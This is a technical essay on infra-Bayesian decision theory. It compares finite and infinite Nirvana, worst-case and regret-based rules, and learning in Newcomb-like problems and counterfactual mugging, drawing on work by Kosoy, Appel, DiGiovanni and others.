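Infinite values complicate the formalism throughout. If the agent could have reached Nirvana in a branch that did not occur, an update would add an infinite amount to the offset, so Kosoy and Appel must first remove such cases. Averaging several hypotheses into a prior also breaks one of their conditions for hypotheses that contain Nirvana, so they must take Nirvana out, average the hypotheses, and put it back.

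Appel later raised a more serious objection, about how such an agent behaves when it is unsure which hypothesis is right. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis on which a bottle contains poison, so that drinking from it is worth 0 and leaving it alone is worth 0.5. On the other hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.1, the agent will certainly leave the bottle alone and get 0.5. The agent would contradict this second hypothesis by drinking, and so reach Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 1, drinking has a value of 0.1 and the agent leaves the bottle alone, but if Nirvana is worth infinity, the agent drinks.

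### Nirvana from conditioning

A finite Nirvana also has a justification independent of Omega. Appel found that Nirvana appears automatically when an agent takes a hypothesis about the whole world, including its own behaviour, and conditions it on following a given policy.

The infra-Bayesian update requires a payoff for each history it removes. After an observation, the agent uses the real payoffs of the removed histories, since it still cares about the branches it did not see. Appel argues that an agent considering one policy does not care in this way about histories in which it acts differently, so a constant should replace their payoffs. The simplest choices are 0, the lowest payoff, and 1, the highest.

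Suppose one distribution gives an act a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. If removed histories count as 0, the first distribution keeps a weight of only 0.2 and gets no offset. It will usually be the worst case, so the agent judges the act by the distribution that gave it a low probability. If removed histories count as 1, the first distribution gets an offset of 0.8 and the second only 0.2. The second is then usually the worst case, so the agent judges the act by the distribution that gave it a high probability. It is therefore better to give the highest payoff to every history in which the agent departs from the policy, as Nirvana does.

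This procedure reproduces the noisy Newcomb values if the hypothesis contains one distribution for each policy, describing what happens when Omega expects that policy and the agent follows it. For two/two and e = 0.01, the agent always takes both boxes, and B is empty with probability 0.99 and full with probability 0.01. When we condition on acting as two/one prescribes, the history with B empty fits and has value 1. The history with B full does not fit, so it has value N. The expected value is 0.99 + 0.01N, the same as in the hard-coded environment with the guess two/two.

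The size of Nirvana depends on the range of payoffs the theory allows. A contradiction leaves an empty set of possibilities, and the worst case over an empty set is the highest value on the scale. That value is 1 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and infinity if they have no upper limit.

The result also depends on whether the agent conditions on its acts or on its whole policy. In the calculation above, the history with an empty B remained after conditioning on two/one because an agent following two/one would also have taken both boxes. If each history also recorded the agent's policy, that history would be labelled two/two, and conditioning on two/one would remove it. Two/one would then be worth 100 even with a perfect Omega and N at only 101. This is the policy-level hypothesis again, and Appel describes the step from such hypotheses to ones about acts alone as allowing the world to mispredict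 the agent.

This conditioning inclines the agent toward actions that are unlikely under its hypothesis. In Appel's example, an agent chooses between a left path worth 0.4 and a right path worth 0.5. Cosmic rays occasionally reverse its choice and damage it so badly that it gets 0. An evidential agent that is almost sure it will go left may avoid the right path, because finding itself there would suggest that cosmic rays had struck.

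Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent's hypothesis is a single distribution that gives a probability of 0.999 to going left unharmed and 0.001 to going right because of cosmic rays. Going left is then worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.999. The agent goes right, but almost all of that value comes from contradicting the hypothesis. Appel fixes this by including a distribution for each choice the agent might intend, each with a 0.001 chance of cosmic rays. The worst-case values become 0.4006 for left and 0.5005 for right, close to the true values.

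### A weaker form of pseudocausality

With infinite Nirvana, a problem is pseudocausal if a wrong guess that could matter always leaves the agent some chance to contradict it. With finite Nirvana, the size of that chance also matters, so Appel defines a graded condition, x-pseudocausality, where x is a number above 0 and at most 1.

Suppose Omega expects policy f and the agent actually follows g. Let μ be a distribution over histories that is possible under f, and let Θ(g) be the set of distributions possible under g. The condition is that, for all such f, g and μ,

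$$\mu(\text{histories that contradict } g) \;\ge\; x \cdot \min_{\nu \in \Theta(g)} d_{TV}(\mu,\nu).$$

The left side is the agent's chance of exposing the wrong guess. On the right, d_TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. It measures how much the wrong guess changes what happens. A guess about a rare situation may therefore have little effect on everything else.

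Appel illustrates the danger with an agent whom the god Anubis judges after death. Anubis guesses what the agent would do in some very rare situation in the afterlife, and on that basis either admits it or has a monster devour it. If the guess is wrong, the agent could lose everything, and it would almost never get the chance to correct the guess. The problem becomes manageable if the guess has less influence on the verdict, or if the agent's ordinary payoffs are small compared with Nirvana.

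Appel proves that the encoding preserves the value of every policy if the problem meets the condition for some x and ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and x, on a scale where Nirvana is worth 1. In noisy transparent Newcomb, the condition is hardest to meet when the agent follows two/one and Omega expects two/two. The agent then contradicts the guess with probability e, and the two distributions are 1 − e apart, so the largest x that works is e/(1 − e), which is 1/99 at e = 0.01. The top payoff of 101 must be at most 1/99 of Nirvana's value, N, so N must be at least 9,999.

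That is slightly more than the 9,802 found above, because the theorem covers every payoff function in the range. The N it requires can be much larger than a particular game needs. In the mugging, the largest x is 1/2, and the theorem requires N to be at least 20,100, although 9,900 is enough for Nesov's payoffs. With a perfect Omega in transparent Newcomb, no x above 0 works, so the theorem doesn't cover any finite N.

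### More rounds instead of more Nirvana

The agent can also make up for a small Nirvana by playing repeatedly. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's noisy Omega errs in one direction only. It always fills B if the agent would take one box on seeing it full, and fills it with probability e if the agent would take both. The prizes are 1,000 and 1,000,000. The loss is 0 for getting 1,001,000, about 0.001 for 1,000,000, and about 0.999 for 1,000. Two/one (taking two boxes when B is empty and one when it is full) is actually the better policy when e is below 0.999.

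In a single round, two/one and two/two have the same worst-case loss, 0.999(1 − e). Gelb's vanishing probability is equivalent to a Nirvana worth the top payoff, so this tie is equivalent to the one at N = 101.

A second round gives two/one a lower average loss than two/two. If Omega guesses two/two both times, an agent following two/one avoids a contradiction only if B is empty both times. Its average loss is 0.999(1 − e)², compared with 0.999(1 − e) for two/two. At e = 0.01, these are about 0.979 and 0.989. Over many rounds, the worst-case average loss of two/one approaches 0.001, its true value, while two/two stays at 0.989.

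Repetition helps because a contradiction in any round removes the losses of every round in that history. The reward for exposing Omega therefore grows with the length of the game, while the loss from one wrong guess stays the same. The improvement is gradual when errors are rare. At e = 0.01, the worst-case average loss of two/one is still about 0.37 over 100 rounds and about 0.04 over 1,000.

### The jump at zero

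With infinite Nirvana, the agent's valuation of the one-shot game changes abruptly when Omega becomes perfect. The next table gives the worst-case value of two/one for prizes of 1 and 100.

| Error rate e | UDT | Infinite Nirvana | N = 9,802 | N = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.10 | 90.10 | 90.10 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 99.01 | 99.01 | 99.01 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 99.90 | 99.90 | 10.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.0001 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
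| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One could blame this failure on the assumption that the predictor is perfect. No real predictor has an error rate of exactly zero, so a theory that fails only in that case might lose nothing of practical importance. Evidential decision theory also has trouble in that case, because an agent that is certain to take one box cannot condition on taking two. A common fix is to add a little noise.

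However many rounds an agent played, it could not be certain whether Omega never errs or errs once in a billion rounds. With infinite Nirvana, the agent would pay almost 100 to enter the game where Omega errs once in a billion rounds, and only 1 to enter the game where Omega never errs. UDT values the two games almost equally, which seems right, because Omega does nearly the same thing in both.

A finite Nirvana removes the jump, but the agent undervalues the game well before e reaches zero. With N at 9,802, the agent values the game at 99.01 when Omega errs once in 100 rounds but at only 1.98 when it errs once in 10,000, even though a more accurate Omega should make one-boxing more attractive. The defence that perfect predictors do not exist fails here because predictors with small error rates are quite possible.

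Errors also help the agent only if they sometimes make Omega fill B after guessing two/two. Suppose Omega leaves B empty for 10% of agents that would take one box, but never fills it for agents that would take two. UDT values two/one at 90.10. An agent with hard-coded environments values that policy at 1, even with infinite Nirvana, because B is always empty after a guess of two/two. This Omega is far from perfect, yet the agent fails in the same way as before. The encoding is therefore at fault, since a policy-level hypothesis gives UDT's values at every error rate, including zero.

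Kosoy and Appel offer two ways to keep hard-coded environments with a perfect Omega. In one, a random coin occasionally overrides the agent's intended action, and Omega guesses only the intention. The agent then has some chance of exposing a wrong guess, but this adds noise that Drescher's original game lacks.

The other repair uses "surmeasures", which can give Nirvana a probability above zero but smaller than any positive real number. If an agent following two/one has such a chance of Nirvana when Omega expects two/two, that environment is infinitely good for it and can no longer be the worst case. The four policies then regain their values of 100, 0, 100 and 1, without any change to the game. This works only if the reward in Nirvana is infinite, because a finite reward multiplied by such a probability adds nothing. An agent that uses surmeasures to handle a perfect Omega would therefore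 also drink from the bottle.

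## When the agent doubts the coin, the mugger or the predictor

In counterfactual mugging, the agent is guaranteed that the coin is fair and that Omega keeps its word. In transparent Newcomb, it is guaranteed that a predictor examined it before filling box B. Outside a thought experiment, an agent would have reason to doubt all three. A worst-case planner that is unsure whether Omega pays out will refuse to pay, but one that is unsure whether anybody predicted its choice can still take only the full box, provided that its hypotheses let the predictor respond to whole policies.

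The figures below are worked examples that use the payoffs from Nesov's and Drescher's games. They give the value of a whole policy before any observation, and the hypotheses are policy-level unless stated otherwise. An agent that conditions on its observations in the ordinary way still refuses to pay the mugger and takes both boxes, whichever of these doubts it has.

### A coin of unknown bias

Let h be the chance of heads. Refusing is worth 0 whatever h is, and paying is worth

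$$10{,}000h - 100(1-h) = 10{,}100h - 100.$$

Paying breaks even at h = 1/101, or about 0.0099. If h could lie anywhere from l to u, the worst case for a payer is h = l, so the worst-case planner pays only if l exceeds 1/101.

An agent can meet this condition while knowing little about the coin. If it knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, it still values paying at 405 or more. But an agent that knows nothing about the coin must allow for h = 0, where a payer loses 100 for certain. No prize on heads would persuade it to pay, because heads never comes up in that case.

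The upper end of the agent's probability range for heads also matters if the agent uses hard-coded environments. If heads might be certain, an agent that would pay may never get the chance to contradict a wrong guess, so the worst case for paying is at most 0, even with infinite Nirvana. An agent with a range from 0.4 to 1 would therefore be indifferent between paying and refusing, although with a policy-level hypothesis it values paying at 3,940.

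### Minimax regret

The worst-case rule is not the only way to choose with a set of probabilities. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same distribution. The regret of policy f is its largest shortfall,

$$R(f) = \max_{P \in C}\Big[\max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_P[U(g)] - \mathbb{E}_P[U(f)]\Big],$$

and the agent picks the policy with the smallest regret. Under total ignorance about the coin, paying has a regret of 100, which arises if the coin always lands tails. Refusing has a regret of 10,000, which arises if it always lands heads. The agent pays.

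More generally, this agent pays exactly when the midpoint of its range exceeds 1/101. In this choice, it therefore behaves like a UDT agent whose precise probability for heads is that midpoint. Elga objects to a similar rule, which values bets by the midpoint of the agent's range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.8, the rule assigns a value of exactly 45 to a ticket that pays 100 if some proposition is true. The agent was meant to hold a range because the evidence doesn't support any exact number, and Elga thinks an exact price is just as suspect as an exact probability.

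Minimax regret avoids part of this objection, because it matches the midpoint only when the agent has two options. But it differs with more options because adding one can change how it ranks the others, which is hardly a point in its favor. Suppose h lies between 0 and 0.05. Paying has a maximum regret of 100 and refusing has one of 405, so the agent pays. Now add a third option, refusing Omega and accepting a side bet that wins 350 on tails and loses 10,000 on heads. If h is 0, the side bet is the best choice, which raises the maximum regret of paying to 450. Refusing both still has a maximum regret of 405, and the side bet has one of 572.5, so the agent now refuses both.

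Minimax regret also works badly with hard-coded environments. If Omega expects payment, refusing on tails leads to Nirvana, so an agent that pays has a regret of N/2 + 50. If Omega expects refusal, paying leads to Nirvana, so an agent that refuses has a regret of N/2. Refusing has the smaller maximum regret by 50, however large N is, so the agent refuses. Nirvana ensures that the worst case is never one where Omega guesses wrong, but an agent that minimises regret counts missing this unattainable reward as a loss.

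### Rules that permit either plan

Maximality rejects a plan only if some other plan beats it under every distribution, while E-admissibility keeps a plan only if it is best under at least one. Neither rule always selects a single plan. If the range for h lies entirely above 1/101, both rules require paying, and if it lies entirely below, both require refusing. If the range includes values on both sides, both rules permit either plan.

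| Range for the chance of heads | Worst case for paying | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3,940 | pay | pay | pay |
| 0.005 to 0.5 | −49.5 | refuse | pay | either |
| 0 to 0.015 | −100 | refuse | refuse | either |
| 0 to 1 | −100 | refuse | pay | either |

With more options, the two permissive rules can permit different choices. Suppose Omega also offers a game of about half the size, in which payers lose 51 on tails and gain 4,999 on heads. The smaller game is worth 5,050h − 51. For every h, at least one of paying in full and refusing is better, so E-admissibility excludes the smaller game. Under total ignorance, maximality permits it, because neither alternative is better for every h. Refusing is worse when heads is likely, and paying in full is worse when heads is nearly impossible.

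An agent that uses E-admissibility must also check the probabilities between the ends of its range. In Troffaes's example of the firm facing uncertain demand, overtime is the best choice when the chance of rising demand is 0.65, but not when it is 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.65, overtime has an expected profit of 378, against 377 for machinery and 370 for doing nothing.

DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* defends maximality as the natural extension of expected utility to sets of probabilities. Under maximality, small improvements to an option often leave the verdict unchanged. If Omega doubled the prize to 20,000, the break-even point would fall to 1/201, but an agent ignorant of the coin would still be free to refuse. DiGiovanni accepts that the rule can permit many options, and suggests choosing among them on other grounds, such as moral constraints. It is hard to see what those grounds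 would be in a game about money alone.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Permissive rules raise a problem over time, since an agent that may do either of two things can drift from one plan to another and end up with a result that it could have foreseen was worse. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality to prevent this. "Strong" maximality drops every plan that the agent likes less than some other, and then any plan that it considers exactly as good as one already dropped. The dynamic version permits a plan at a given moment if it meets two conditions:

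- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available;
- no other plan that meets this condition was better at an earlier moment.

*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) recommends this rule for agents with imprecise probabilities. The rule determines which plans are permissible, and the agent then chooses among them by a further criterion, such as the worst case or minimax regret.

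Even without a predictor, a rule applied to plans can forbid an act that the same rule permits when applied to single choices. In an example from a reader of *Winning isn't enough*, a friend will donate 1,000 to a research programme, or 2,000 if you endorse it, or nothing if you advise against it. You can't tell whether the programme does good or harm, so the expected benefit of each 1,000, θ, could be anything from −10 to 10. Investigating is equally likely to raise or lower θ by 0.1. If you plan to endorse the programme on good news and oppose it on bad news, the expected benefit is ½ × 2(θ + 0.1), or θ + 0.1. Saying nothing is worth θ. The plan is better by 0.1 for every value of θ, so maximality over plans forbids silence. After good news, however, endorsing is worth 2(θ + 0.1) and silence is worth θ + 0.1. Either could be larger, so maximality applied to that single choice permits both.

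The same reader then objects to the further criterion. Suppose it ranks silence first, endorsing regardless second and the conditional plan last. The agent rules out silence because the conditional plan beats it, and then endorses regardless, even though the only standard that compares silence with endorsing regardless ranks silence higher. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that they had in mind criteria whose top-ranked option always survives maximality. The worst-case rule and minimax regret both qualify, because a plan that is worse than another under every distribution in a closed set also has a lower worst case and a higher maximum regret.

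None of this makes the agent pay on tails. Before the toss, Dynamic Strong Maximality permits paying, and requires it if the whole range for h lies above 1/101. After tails, refusing is better under every distribution, so paying fails the rule's first condition. The second condition compares only plans that pass the first, and refusing is now the only one that does.

Petersen proves that agents following the rule never abandon a permissible plan. For agents that do not bind themselves, Petersen's proofs rely on the assumption, among others, that preferences between plans stay the same as events unfold, but in the mugging these preferences reverse. Petersen also uses precise probabilities throughout and lets only preferences be incomplete, so the theorems don't directly cover an agent with a range for h.

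Petersen also considers resolute agents, which keep to their initial plan, and remarks that AI alignment researchers often discuss resoluteness informally as "updatelessness". Under total ignorance about the coin, a resolute agent that chooses among permitted plans by minimax regret pays on tails, but one that chooses the plan with the best worst case refuses.

Clifton and DiGiovanni do not require resoluteness. They consider whether an agent that reapplies the rule at every step will contradict itself, and reply that it should also rule out plans that look dominated from an earlier perspective, but only among plans that are acceptable from its present one. If the coin lands tails, this leaves no plans to rule out.

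### A mugger who may not pay

Suppose now that the coin is certainly fair but the mugger may be dishonest. A dishonest mugger asks for 100 on tails and gives nothing on heads, whatever the agent's policy. Paying is then worth −50, and refusing is worth 0.

The result depends on how the agent combines this hypothesis with the original one. Aryal and colleagues distinguish two operations. A "Knightian mixture" pools the members of both hypotheses into one set and attaches no weights to them. A "classical mixture" gives each hypothesis a prior weight and averages. Plainer names are unweighted and weighted combination. If V_A(f) and V_B(f) are the worst-case values of policy f under hypotheses A and B, then

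$$V_{\text{unweighted}}(f) = \min\{V_A(f),\,V_B(f)\}, \qquad V_{\text{weighted}}(f) = w\,V_A(f) + (1-w)\,V_B(f).$$

In the weighted case, the agent still assumes the worst within each hypothesis, but it weights the hypotheses instead of assuming that the worst one is true. Let w be the weight on the honest Omega.

| Policy | Honest Omega | Dishonest mugger | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
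| pay | 4,950 | −50 | −50 | 5,000w − 50 |
| refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent refuses if the combination is unweighted, just as it would if it were certain the mugger was dishonest. If the combination is weighted, the agent pays whenever w is above 0.01. The offset doesn't change either result, since it only makes the agent's choice on tails agree with its plan.

The agent can nest the two operations. If it knows only that w lies in some range, it pays if the lower end exceeds 0.01. An unweighted combination is the extreme case in which w could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent also doubts the coin, and the chance of heads could be as low as 0.1 under either hypothesis, it pays only if the weight on honesty exceeds 0.09.

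A more believable swindler would skip the coin and ask everyone for money. Paying is then worth −100 under the dishonest hypothesis, and the agent pays only if w is above 2/101, or about 0.02. An honest Omega asks only half the time, so a request is evidence of dishonesty. At the break-even point, an ordinary update on the request would lower the probability of honesty from about 0.02 to 0.01. The infra-Bayesian update accounts for this evidence by halving the weight of the honest hypothesis and keeping the full weight of the dishonest one. It then adds the value of heads back through the offset.

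Weighted agents are vulnerable to large promises. If the prize is R and the dishonest mugger uses a coin, an agent that gives honesty weight w pays whenever R exceeds 100/w. With a weight of one in a million, it will pay 100 to anyone who promises more than 100 million, unless it becomes more suspicious as the promise grows. UDT with a precise prior has the same weakness. The unweighted agent does not, but it would also refuse to pay an Omega that was almost certainly honest.

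Aryal and colleagues measured this trade-off in a different game. Agents repeatedly chose between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a prior probability. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in. The results below are for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher estimated value.

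| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 |

Leaving out the weights protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but left it substantially worse off when the danger was rare. The same is true of the mugging, where this caution costs the agent an expected 4,950 each time Omega is honest.

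Minimax regret again favours paying when the alternative to Omega is a dishonest mugger, since a payer's regret is at most 50 and a refuser's can reach 4,950. It favours refusing when the alternative is No-mega, a predictor that gives 10,000 to those who would refuse Omega, because a payer's regret can then reach 10,000 while a refuser's is still at most 4,950. The worst-case rule is indifferent in the No-mega case, because each policy earns nothing from one of the two predictors.

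### A predictor who may not exist

In transparent Newcomb, the natural doubt is whether anyone made a prediction. Suppose that if no one did, somebody fills box B with probability q, regardless of the agent's policy. A policy's name again lists the act on seeing B empty, then the act on seeing B full.

| Policy | Perfect predictor, policy-level | Perfect predictor, hard-coded | No predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
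| one/one | 100 | 0 | 100q |
| one/two | 0 | 0 | 101q |
| two/one | 100 | 1 | 1 + 99q |
| two/two | 1 | 1 | 1 + 100q |

Without a predictor, taking both boxes is always better, but only slightly. Two/two beats two/one by q, because the agent finds B full with probability q and then picks up the extra 1. The choice is between these two policies. The next table combines the hypotheses in all four possible ways, with w as the weight on the predictor. The figures in brackets are for q = 0.5 and w = 0.9.

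| Predictor | Combination | Two/one | Two/two | On seeing B full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy-level | unweighted | 1 + 99q (50.5) | 1 (1) | one box |
| hard-coded | unweighted | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | tie |
| hard-coded | weighted | 1 + 99q(1 − w) (5.95) | 1 + 100q(1 − w) (6) | two boxes |
| policy-level | weighted | 100w + (1 − w)(1 + 99q) (95.05) | w + (1 − w)(1 + 100q) (6) | one box if 99w > (1 − w)q |

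With the policy-level hypothesis, doubt does little harm. In the weighted case, a weight w above 0.01 on the predictor is enough for one-boxing whatever q is, because 99w then exceeds 1 − w. In the unweighted case, no weight is needed. Doubt also gives the agent a reason to take both boxes when B is empty. With a certain and perfect predictor, one/one and two/one tied, but now B might be empty, and taking both boxes is then worth 1 more.

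The agent with hard-coded environments does worse. It was already indifferent, since either policy guaranteed it only 1. Any weight on the absent predictor breaks this tie in favour of two boxes, because the policies differ only by the extra q(1 − w). At w = 0.999 the agent is almost sure that it faces a perfect predictor, yet it takes both boxes and so finds B empty if the predictor is real.

The policy-level result has limits. If q might be 0, both policies can end up with an empty box and a payoff of 1, so the unweighted agent is indifferent again. The result can also fail if the predictor errs at a rate e. When the predictor is present, mistaken fillings raise the two-boxer's expected payoff to 1 + 100e. If q is less than e, the absent predictor is the worst case for both policies, and two-boxing has the higher payoff. For small e, the agent takes one box only if q is greater than 100e/99.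 With an error rate of 0.01, it one-boxes if q is 0.02 but not if q is 0.005.

### Why doubt works differently in the two problems

Adding an unweighted hypothesis can never raise a policy's worst case, so its effect on the agent's choice depends on which policy it hurts. A dishonest mugger hurts only the payer, whose worst case falls from 4,950 to −50, while the refuser's stays at 0. An absent predictor hurts only the one-boxer, whose worst case falls from 100 to 1 + 99q. This is still above the two-boxer's worst case of 1, which occurs when the predictor is real.

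The difference comes from when each agent makes its sacrifice. The payer hands over 100 on tails, when it has won nothing, and relies on a reward in another branch, so it loses the money if that reward doesn't exist. The one-boxer follows two/one, so it gives up 1 only when B is full and it is already collecting 100. If B is empty, it takes the 1 from box A. An agent following one/one would leave that 1 behind and could end up with 100q, which is less than 1 if q is below 0.01.

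A critic may find the one-boxer's caution strange when B is visibly full. Taking both boxes fails if the predictor is perfect, but then B would have been empty. An agent that takes both boxes when B is full therefore has proof that no perfect predictor was at work. The worst-case planner still leaves the 1 behind, for the same reason a UDT agent does. Someone who rejects that reason when the agent is certain of the predictor will also reject it when the agent has doubts.

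### Choosing a set and choosing a prior

A UDT agent with a precise prior must weigh the same doubts. Where each hypothesis contains just one distribution per policy, the agent assigns each policy the same value as the weighted policy-level combination does. If it doubts the coin, it pays when its expected chance of heads exceeds 1/101. If it doubts the mugger, it pays when its probability that the mugger is honest exceeds 0.01. If it doubts the predictor, it takes one box when 99w exceeds (1 − w)q. A UDT agent that is suspicious enough of Omega therefore also refuses to pay.

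The UDT agent does better than the unweighted planner when both are judged by the UDT agent's own prior. With even odds that the mugger is honest, the UDT agent values paying at 2,450, while the planner refuses and gets 0. Judged by guaranteed expected value, the planner does better, with 0 against −50. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that appeals to "winning" cannot decide between ways of forming beliefs, because one needs beliefs to say what wins.

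Critics of precise priors usually object that the choice of numbers is arbitrary. *Should you go with your best guess?* illustrates this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 long. The chance of a side shorter than 1/2 is 1/2 if you spread your probability evenly over side lengths, but 1/4 if you spread it evenly over the areas of the faces, and nothing about the factory favours either choice.

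In the mugging, this kind of arbitrariness rarely changes the decision. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over the possible values of h gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it spreads its probability evenly over the k-th root of h instead, heads gets 1/(k + 1). The agent becomes indifferent between paying and refusing only when it uses the hundredth root, which gives heads a probability of 1/101. A UDT agent that is ignorant of the coin will therefore pay under almost any description it would think of using.

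The set is also partly arbitrary, since someone must decide where it ends. DiGiovanni grants this but distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. The more serious kind occurs when an agent's beliefs go beyond what it can justify from its evidence and general principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Picking one exact probability is often arbitrary in this way. Drawing an exact boundary around a vague range is less serious, because the agent needs some boundary to calculate and does not claim that it marks anything real.

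A commenter on the essay replied that the problem recurs, because it is unclear how much justification a probability needs to belong in the set. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* likewise treats the range's vagueness as a sign that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. DiGiovanni answers that every account of rational belief has to balance vague principles, and that this doesn't count in favour of exact numbers.

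That seems a fair defence of holding imprecise beliefs, but a less convincing defence of acting on the worst case. Suppose one agent's probability range for the coin is 0.009 to 0.6 and another's is 0.011 to 0.6. Paying has a worst case of −9.1 for the first agent, which refuses, and 11.1 for the second, which pays. The worst-case rule makes the decision depend entirely on the boundary, which is the part of the set that the agent had least reason to place where it did. Maximality is less sensitive, because moving the boundary only changes whether refusing is permitted. A narrow range such as 0.4 to 0.6 avoids the difficulty under either rule, but then a precise prior anywhere in the range gives the same answer.

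The case for a set of probabilities is stronger when its limits come from something the agent knows. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, an agent knew that one slot machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities might change at every step. An agent using the worst-case rule needs only these limits to choose the second machine. A Bayesian agent also needs a prior, and its choice depends on which prior within the limits it uses, though with a uniform prior it also chooses the second machine. In the mugging, the agent is not given such limits for the coin or for Omega's honesty.

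Infra-Bayesian agents must also choose a prior. They normally learn by giving weights to many hypotheses and assuming the worst only within each one, so they need weights as well as boundaries for the set each hypothesis describes. They must also decide which doubts to weight and which to leave open within a hypothesis. That decision determines whether an agent pays a mugger who may be lying, even if the weight it would give to honesty is as low as 0.02.

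## Repeated play and what an agent can learn

Every agent so far has started with a correct description of Omega's game, or with a short list of descriptions that included a correct one. An agent without such a description must learn from experience how its choices affect its payoff. If the games repeat, an infra-Bayesian agent can learn to pay in counterfactual mugging. A learner that experiments with whole plans succeeds in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, although Kosoy has argued that nobody should expect a learner to succeed there.

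### Regret and learnability

Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the right hypothesis from the start. (Minimax regret, the rule for choosing under uncertainty, uses a different comparison.) For hypotheses that contain many distributions, Kosoy and Appel compare worst cases. Let $r_n$ be the reward in round n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be a discount factor below 1. Total utility is

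$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n,$$

so a steady reward of 0.7 is worth 0.7. If $V_\Theta(\pi)$ is the lowest expected utility that hypothesis Θ allows for policy π, the regret of π on Θ is

$$R(\pi,\Theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_\Theta(\pi') - V_\Theta(\pi).$$

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret shrinks to zero on every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on which hypothesis is true. As γ rises, early rounds count for less, so experimenting in them adds less to the agent's regret.

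Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose the agent goes to heaven forever if its first move is X and to hell forever if it is Y under one hypothesis, and the reverse under another. Whatever the agent does first, it has large regret under one of the hypotheses. Learning theorists call such irreversible mistakes traps, and neither ordinary nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to act when traps are possible.

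If a class is learnable, an agent that is optimal for a prior over the class will learn it. Kosoy and Appel prove this in *Belief functions and decision theory*, and the reasoning is short. Give each hypothesis $\Theta_i$ a positive weight $\zeta_i$, with weights that sum to 1. Let $\pi^\zeta$ be the policy with the highest weighted value, and $\pi_\gamma$ any policy that learns the class. Then, for each hypothesis $\Theta_j$,

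$$\zeta_j R(\pi^\zeta,\Theta_j) \;\le\; \sum_i \zeta_i R(\pi^\zeta,\Theta_i) \;\le\; \sum_i \zeta_i R(\pi_\gamma,\Theta_i) \;\to\; 0.$$

The first step holds because regret is never negative, and the second because $\pi^\zeta$ does at least as well as $\pi_\gamma$ on the weighted average. Dividing by $\zeta_j$ gives the result. The bound is looser for hypotheses with lower weights. For a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001, it is 1,000 times the weighted average.

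Suppose the mugger may be dishonest, and the agent gives honesty a weight of w. Omega tosses a new coin each round, and the agent plans to pay until a toss lands heads and brings no gift, then refuse forever. If the mugger is dishonest, the agent makes at most one payment on average before the first heads, so its expected loss is at most 100 in total. If Omega is honest, the plan earns an expected 4,950 per round. Paying in a single round is worthwhile only if w is above 0.01, but over 1,000 undiscounted rounds, a weight of about 1 in 50,000 is enough.

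An agent that leaves the mugger's honesty unweighted never learns whether the mugger is honest. The same plan has a worst case slightly below 0, so the agent refuses in every round, and it can't tell the two kinds of mugger apart because both give a refuser nothing on heads. Aryal and colleagues accept similar behaviour in their experiment with two slot machines whose odds might change at every step. Their agent would stay with the second machine even if the first repeatedly paid more, because an adversary might be using the first as bait. The agent can still have low regret, because it is already doing as well as its single hypothesis can guarantee.

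### Learners that value single acts

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has trouble with predictors. Aryal and colleagues trace the formal study of this problem to *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each act and favour the act with the highest estimate. They found that when the environment responds to the learner's policy, such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy and may never settle on the optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if all its acts are best given how the environment responds to that policy.

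Repeated play can teach a learner to two-box in Newcomb's problem with a closed box. Suppose the open box holds 1, the closed box holds 10 or nothing, and the learner takes only the closed box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not which choice the learner will make, and fills the closed box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 1. Because two-boxing pays 1 more on average whatever p is, the learner shifts towards it, which lowers p. It ends up earning 1 per round, although a committed one-boxer would earn 10.

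Kosoy has said that an ordinary learner does succeed in the original Newcomb's problem. The two claims are compatible because they concern different predictors. If Omega foresees each act, including the learner's random experiments, one-boxing yields 10 each round and two-boxing yields 1, so the learner soon learns to one-box.

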